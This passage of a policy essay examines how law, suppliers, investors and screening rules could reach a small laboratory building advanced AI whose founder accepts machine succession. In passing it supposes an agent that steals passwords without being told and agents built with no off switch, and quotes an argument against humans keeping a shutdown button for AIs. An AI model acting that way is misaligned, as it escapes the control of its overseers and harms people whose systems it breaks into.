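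The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so it does not apply to most hobbyists. It also covers only products that people supply to others, so negligence law would apply instead if a system escaped from the laboratory before anyone had sold it.

### When a developer cannot pay

A small company's inability to pay for a catastrophe can distort its safety decisions. Suppose the company has $3 million, and its agent has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $10 million. A safety test that costs $1 million and halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, so it is well worth doing.

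The laboratory, however, can lose no more than $3 million, so its expected payment is $3,000 without the test and $1,500 with it. On purely financial grounds, it should pay no more than $1,500 for the test. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A company with $100 billion would count nearly the whole $5 million benefit.

Shareholders in a limited company can normally lose only what they put in. Founders can be personally liable for their own negligence, but few could pay $10 billion in damages. Many founders will be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit, because they do not want to hurt anyone.

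A court could in principle order a developer to stop before it causes harm. Lawyers are doubtful, as the title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* suggests. American claimants usually have to show that they personally face a concrete and imminent injury, and a catastrophe that might harm everyone at an unknown date does not easily meet that test. It would be even harder to persuade a judge that five people with 64 chips were about to cause such a catastrophe.

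### Computer crime and export controls

Criminal law can deter people who have no money, because they can still go to prison. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who breaks into a protected computer, and someone who tells an agent to do so is as guilty as someone who types the commands. But the main offenses require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent started stealing passwords to earn money without being told to, prosecutors would have to prove what its developer knew and intended. The act does not make it a crime to build an agent that might do this.

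American export controls also apply to individuals. Sending an H100 to China requires a license, and the government has been tightening such rules. EconoTimes reported in November that Nvidia had told its partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. The controls on models are much looser. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, again with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted open-weight models in any case, and the controls generally do not cover information that a developer publishes openly, so the laboratory can post its model online even if people in China will download it.

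### Companies that can say no

A small project depends on other companies for almost everything, and some of them could stop it faster than a court could.

The cloud company that rents out the chips has the most direct control, since it can close the account within minutes. Its terms of service typically forbid hacking and other illegal uses, but not an attempt to build AGI. The provider also has little idea what a customer is training, because it can see how hard the chips are working and how much data goes in and out, but customers expect it not to read their code. An order for 64 chips, or eight standard servers, is too ordinary to stand out. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs, but this would not have covered a domestic customer with eight servers.

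Cloud companies' willingness to turn customers away also depends on the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster during the recent shortage to trying to buy drugs. When servers are that scarce, a supplier can refuse a worrying customer and quickly find another. By late November, some sellers had idle servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, which gave them a reason to ask fewer questions. A developer who buys the chips doesn't need a cloud provider's approval.

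OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can monitor how customers use their models, and they forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. This rule exists mainly to protect the companies' business, but it would probably be the first to restrict the laboratory if it wanted to distill one of those models. The laboratory could avoid the rule by using an open-weight model. Some open-weight licenses prohibit harmful uses, but the model's developer cannot tell what happens on someone else's computer.

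Code hosts can remove a dangerous project, but usually after people have copied it. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but copies stayed in circulation. The same would happen with a more dangerous model, so removal would mainly slow its spread to people who had not noticed it earlier.

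Investors could release their money in stages or insist on outside testing. But an investor who hopes to beat the large companies may press for speed instead, and one who shares the founder's views about succession will not object to those views.

No law described here requires the laboratory to buy insurance against an AI catastrophe, and many insurers would rather not sell it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer could make a small company safer by inspecting it, charging more for dangerous work and refusing to cover the most dangerous work, but an insurer that excludes AI harm has little reason to check how a customer tests its models. If legislators made insurance compulsory, a small developer might be unable to find cover it could afford.

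### The right to compute

Some legislators want to protect small developers from future restrictions. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law. It requires any state government restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has since produced a model version for other states.

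The wording is close to the test that American courts use for laws that limit fundamental rights, and governments often fail that test. Montana could probably still stop someone from running a system about to attack the power grid. It would have much more trouble defending a rule requiring everyone with 64 chips to register, because most of those people are harmless and a narrower rule might be enough.

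The law protects less than its name suggests. It covers only lawful purposes, so it is no defense to hacking. It limits only Montana's state and local governments, so Congress could still ban superintelligence there and cloud companies could still refuse a customer. The imaginary laboratory could not avoid California's rules on training data by moving to Montana if it still offered its models to Californians. The law would mainly affect state officials who wanted to monitor small projects before there was clear evidence of danger, when monitoring would be most useful.

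### Which rules reach whom

The hobbyist in the table works alone on a home computer and adapts open-weight models. The large laboratory trains models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, earns more than $500 million a year and sells its products worldwide.

| Rule | Hobbyist | Five-person laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, including the heavier duties |
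| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Yes, including the heavier duties |
| California's training-data law | If the public can use the system | If the public can use the system | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Rarely | Yes, if it offers a language model in Europe | Yes |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Only if the Commission designates the model | Only if the Commission designates the model | Yes |
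| China's generative AI measures | If it offers a public service there | If it offers a public service there | If it offers a public service there |
| South Korea's main safety duties | No | No | Yes, if its systems meet the further conditions |
| Negligence | Yes, but can pay very little | Yes, up to about $3 million | Yes, and can pay for all but the worst disasters |
| EU product liability (from 9 December 2026) | Not for non-commercial open-source software | Yes, for products it supplies in Europe | Yes |
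| Computer crime law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US export controls | Yes, mainly on chips | Yes, mainly on chips | Yes, mainly on chips |
| Cloud companies' terms | No, on a home computer | Yes | Only for the chips it rents |
| Investors' conditions | No | Yes, unless the founder pays | Yes |
| Insurers' conditions | No | Only if it buys cover | Only if it buys cover |

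## Whether stated beliefs can be grounds for oversight

No law that now applies to a five-person laboratory depends on whether its founder wants machines to take over. Legislators could write one that does, but in the United States the First Amendment limits what governments may do about people's opinions. It does not bind private companies, and an investor or employer can ask about such views without any new law.

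### Licensing by opinion

If Congress required a license to train advanced AI and refused it to anyone who favored machine succession, a court would almost certainly call this viewpoint discrimination. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Viewpoint Discrimination* explains that a government discriminates by content when it restricts speech on a subject, and by viewpoint when it singles out one opinion on that subject. Courts are especially hostile to viewpoint discrimination. Under this law, a founder who said that humans should stay in charge forever could still get a license, but one who said that they should step aside would be refused.

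Government lawyers might answer that the license regulates an activity, not speech. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument on 31 March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about a Colorado law against therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the law let counselors affirm a client's identity but not help to change it. The Court decided that, for a counselor who only talks with clients, the law restricted speech and not just professional conduct. The vote was 8 to 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026), and Justice Neil Gorsuch described the First Amendment as a shield against "any effort to enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech".

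Training a model involves much more than talking, so *Chiles* does not stop Congress from regulating it. But a license that depends on opinions would probably have to pass strict scrutiny, the test the Court ordered for Colorado's law on remand. The government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing human extinction is plainly a compelling interest, but the law would be poorly tailored to it, because it would deny a license to a cautious developer who favors succession and grant one to a reckless developer who does not.

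Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter in *Chiles*, thought courts should uphold rules on professional conduct that burden speech only incidentally. The license would fail even under her approach, because its whole purpose would be to test opinions. A safety test that every developer has to pass would be much easier to defend. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* notes that even for therapy, a viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question".

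Two Supreme Court decisions from 1971 suggest what a regulator could ask license applicants. In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona*, the Court ruled that Arizona could not reject a bar applicant for refusing to say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or any group that advocated violent revolution. On the same day, in a New York case, the Court allowed a narrower question about whether applicants had knowingly joined such a group and specifically intended to further its violent aims. By analogy, a regulator could probably ask whether an applicant plans to release an agent that nobody can shut down, but not whether the applicant believes humanity deserves to survive.

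Officials also cannot get around the rule by pressuring a founder's suppliers. A New York regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly pressed insurers and banks to drop the National Rifle Association because it advocated gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously revived the group's lawsuit in 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024). Faegre Drinker (2024) explains that Vullo was free to criticize the association but not to threaten companies with enforcement in order to suppress its views. A senator may therefore call Sutton's philosophy monstrous, but a regulator would break the law by hinting that a cloud company would face an investigation unless it closed Oak Lab's account over that philosophy.

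### Advocating succession

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court set a strict test for when a government may punish speech that incites a crime. It overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. According to the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)*, a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, contrasts such incitement with "mere advocacy".

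Successionist statements fall well short of incitement. Building a machine that could surpass humanity is currently legal, so recommending it is not recommending a crime. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act passed, the law would still protect a lecturer who told an audience that the ban was wrong and that people ought to defy it someday, but it would not protect a founder who told an engineer to start a forbidden training run that night.

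The requirement that the crime be imminent suits a mob better than a research program, which might take ten years to do any harm. But people who agree to build a banned system and take a step toward building it can still be guilty of conspiracy, however far off the result is.

### Is an AI system speech?

A developer might argue that the code itself is protected expression. The leading cases involved encryption and copyright. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who objected to needing an export license to publish an encryption program. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas.

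*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) limited the protection that code receives as speech. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but it applied a less demanding test to regulation of what the program did when someone ran it, and ruled against the magazine.

On this reasoning, a founder could not defend running a dangerous agent by calling it an expression of his philosophy. A rule against publishing research, such as the restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty, would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a paper on training methods is ordinary speech. Model parameters are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument, so they communicate less than source code does. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects parameters.

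### Belief and expression in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights lets governments restrict expression more than the US First Amendment does. Article 9 gives absolute protection to holding a belief but allows limits on acting on it. Article 10 allows restrictions on expression if they have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety. Judges weigh the restriction against its purpose, while US courts start from a near-ban on rules that target a viewpoint.

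A government's worry is not enough to justify excluding people for their opinions. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had violated a language teacher's rights by dismissing her for her activity in the Communist Party. The judges considered that her job involved no inherent security risk and that nobody had shown she indoctrinated her pupils. A government would have a better case for excluding someone with access to a dangerous AI system, because that job does involve security risks, but it would still need evidence about the individual.

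EU countries must also ban private employers from discriminating on grounds of religion or belief. Britain has a similar law, and its tribunals decide which beliefs it protects using a test from *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), which concerned a man's convictions about climate change. The belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty part of human life, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. Under a later ruling, only extreme views, comparable to Nazism, fail the last requirement. Shiller's proposal, in which nobody uses force and humanity dwindles by choice, might well qualify, but the opinion that machines should kill everyone would not.

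### When a statement is evidence

American law lets officials use a person's words to prove intent. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a longer sentence for a man who had chosen his victim by race, and confirmed that prosecutors may use speech as evidence of motive or intent. A year earlier, in *Dawson v. Delaware*, it had overturned a death sentence because prosecutors told the jury that a murderer belonged to a white racist prison gang. His membership was unrelated to the murder, so it proved only that he held repugnant beliefs.

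If a small laboratory's agent stole passwords, some of the founder's earlier statements would help prosecutors to prove intent far more than others:

| Founder's statement | What it shows | Reasonable official response |
|---|---|---|
| "Machines will replace us one day." | A forecast | None |
| "I would be at peace with that." | Acceptance of succession | None by itself; possible evidence of motive after a suspicious act |
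| "Our agents will have no off switch, because they deserve to continue." | A plan for the system | Inspect it, if the law requires a way to shut it down |
| "Leave the network open tonight so it can get out." | Intent to commit a particular act | Intervene at once |

Real remarks can fall between these rows. In the *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted on Slashdot, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want "a button" to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He is objecting to the general assumption that people should control AIs. He doesn't say that Oak Lab's agents will lack an off switch, but the remark bears much more directly on safety than his comment that human DNA isn't sacred. It gives an inspector a good reason to ask how Oak Lab would stop an agent, though inspectors should ask every laboratory that anyway.

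### Who may handle anthrax, warheads and money

Governments already screen people before giving them access to some dangerous materials. Under the US select agent program, anyone who wants access to listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, must submit fingerprints and pass an FBI check. Grounds for refusal include a conviction for a serious crime, illegal drug use, certain psychiatric histories, and reasonable suspicion of involvement with a group that engages in terrorism or deliberate violence. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess people's suitability before they start and monitor them for changes in behavior.

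The FBI's check does not ask applicants whether the planet would be better off without people. One of the radical environmentalists Torres describes could pass it if he had never acted on his views or joined a violent group. Questions about philosophy might not close this gap. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001; he died before any trial. He had worked on vaccines for years and could easily have given reassuring answers about the value of human life. A panel of experts later reviewed his psychiatric records and found that his history, including break-ins and obsessive behavior, should have kept him away from anthrax.

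The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program screens people with access to nuclear weapons, certain nuclear materials and related facilities. They need a high-level security clearance, and every year they undergo a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation, and random drug and alcohol tests. Their attitudes can count against them, because the clearance rules list sympathy with people who use violence to overthrow the government as a possible concern. Courts allow this partly because nobody has a right to a clearance for the government's own secrets and weapons. A founder who works with his own money and rented chips would have a much stronger case against such screening.

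The British financial regulator's fitness test covers honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Banks must repeat the assessment every year for staff who could do significant harm. Past fraud counts heavily against a banker, but believing that capitalism is doomed does not disqualify him. The test also covers some misconduct outside work, but under the regulator's guidance, lawful opinions are not proof of unfitness simply because others find them offensive.

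All three systems screen people because of what they can access, and none exempts small organizations. A comparable rule for AI would apply once a system had shown dangerous capabilities, and would cover anyone who could copy its parameters or turn off its monitoring. It would disqualify someone for having hidden test results, but not for giving a lecture on cosmic evolution. The comparison fails before a dangerous system exists, because officials can list anthrax knowing what it does, but can't list an algorithm that a small team has yet to discover.

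### Trusting the amateurs

The FBI chose a different approach for amateur biologists after a bad start. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo who used harmless bacteria in his work, called for help when his wife died in her sleep. Emergency workers noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008, but hobbyists had learned that an unusual interest could get them investigated.

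The bureau then began building relationships with amateur biologists. Its agents sponsored and attended iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and in 2012 the bureau invited amateurs from several countries to a meeting in California. It also gave them local contacts to call if they saw something alarming. Meanwhile, community laboratories had written codes of ethics, and their members could consult professional biosafety experts. None of these measures required anyone to pass a background check or explain their views on humanity.

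This outreach costs little, and it gives officials information they could hardly get by force, because members of a small community notice odd behavior long before an inspector does. Some amateurs disliked being asked to watch their friends. There has been no biohacker catastrophe, but that doesn't prove the outreach worked, since making a dangerous pathogen at home is difficult. Friendly meetings also wouldn't stop someone who wanted to do harm.

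Outreach to small AGI projects would be most useful when there is nothing to screen formally. An official whom programmers trust might hear early that someone's cheap training method works surprisingly well. But programmers would stop calling if they thought the official was keeping a list of successionists.

### Employers and investors

In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI parted with an employee, Michael Druggan, over opinions about human survival that he had posted on X. Druggan wrote that humans could "pass the torch" to a more intelligent species, and when another user said they would prefer their child to live, he replied, "Selfish tbh". Pressed further, he said that his ideal future was one of peaceful coexistence and that he did not regard extinction as good in itself, but he thought superintelligence was valuable enough to make extinction "a risk worth taking". Musk had publicly stated his opposing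 view long before, in his story about Larry Page.

Druggan's clarification matters because someone who read only "Selfish tbh" might conclude that he wanted people to die. But his milder position is arguably more relevant to an employer. Engineers constantly have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and he had said publicly that he would accept a very large risk on everyone's behalf.

Some states limit what private employers can punish employees for. California bars employers from trying to control employees' political activities, which its courts have understood to include championing a cause. An employee dismissed there for successionist posts could argue that the posts were protected political activity. The employer would reply that anyone who helps decide whether a system is safe has to share the company's aim of keeping people alive. That reply is stronger if the employee is a safety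 engineer than if they are an accountant.

A company's declared loyalty to humanity is no substitute for outside inspection. Druggan's departure does not show that xAI screens out carelessness. In Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), former engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. No court has tested his account yet. If his account is true, xAI got rid of an engineer who worried about the safety of its products in the same year that it got rid of Druggan, who worried too little about humanity.

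Investors are also free to ask, but none appears to have published a question about succession that it asks founders. The closest thing is a general statement of purpose from xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. He left the company to start an investment firm that would support AI safety and back start-ups whose systems "advance humanity" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Faggella could say that a worthy successor advances humanity's deepest purpose, so the phrase would not exclude him.

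A concerned investor would do better to write conditions into the contract, such as staged payments, outside tests and a veto over publishing the parameters. These terms would still bind a founder who changed his mind after the money arrived, and the investor can check whether he has kept them.

### Intent against capability

The case for considering intent begins with ordinary moral judgment. An AI Frontiers essay argues that if someone is trying very hard to do something that may endanger humankind, others should at least ask whether that person should be trying. The essay applies this to everyone who sets out to build AGI, including companies that promise to benefit humanity. It therefore supports judging developers by what they plan to build and release, but gives no reason to treat a successionist's plan differently from an identical plan by someone else.

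There is a reasonable argument for treating a developer's stated beliefs as grounds for oversight. Many safety rules work only if developers choose honest tests, report bad results and stop when told to, and a founder who would accept a loss of human control has less reason to cooperate. That founder's laboratory may therefore be more dangerous than another with equally capable systems.

Opponents reply that a founder's statements may be insincere. He may exaggerate to attract attention, or profess a love of humanity that he does not feel. Beliefs can change, as Shapiro's did when he gave up the view that humans should make way for a superior species. An official would also have to decide who counts as a successionist. Torres describes people who reject AI successionism but hope to become posthumans themselves, and they could truthfully answer "no" on a form that asked whether they support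 AI successionism.

A hypothetical example shows how little a test of opinion might achieve. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 developers accept succession, and that 10% of them would skip a vital safety test, compared with 2% of the rest. Successionists are five times as likely to skip the test, but they account for only 5 of the 24 developers who would do so. Barring all 50 would leave the 19 others who would skip it at work and exclude 45 people who would have run it. If half of the successionists hid their opinion, the ban would catch only two or three of the developers who would skip the test.

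Defenders of an intent test can answer that recklessness comes in degrees. A developer who skips a safety test because he does not mind the outcome may also ignore warnings that would stop a merely careless one. If each of the five were ten times as dangerous as each of the 19, they would account for 72 percent of the total danger. A founder who admits to such a view can also lose customers, colleagues and a job, so an unprompted admission is better evidence of sincerity than a slogan about helping humanity.

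That argument supports listening to people who speak freely, but it doesn't support penalties, because an admission is informative only while people make it voluntarily. Many already keep quiet. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Samuel explains that the successionists at Faggella's symposium knew their view was taboo, and that the invitation allowed only keynote speakers to be quoted by name. If a license depended on what founders said they believed, those who meant to act on the view would be the first to hide it. Colleagues, investors and officials would then lose a warning that Sutton, for one, now gives voluntarily.
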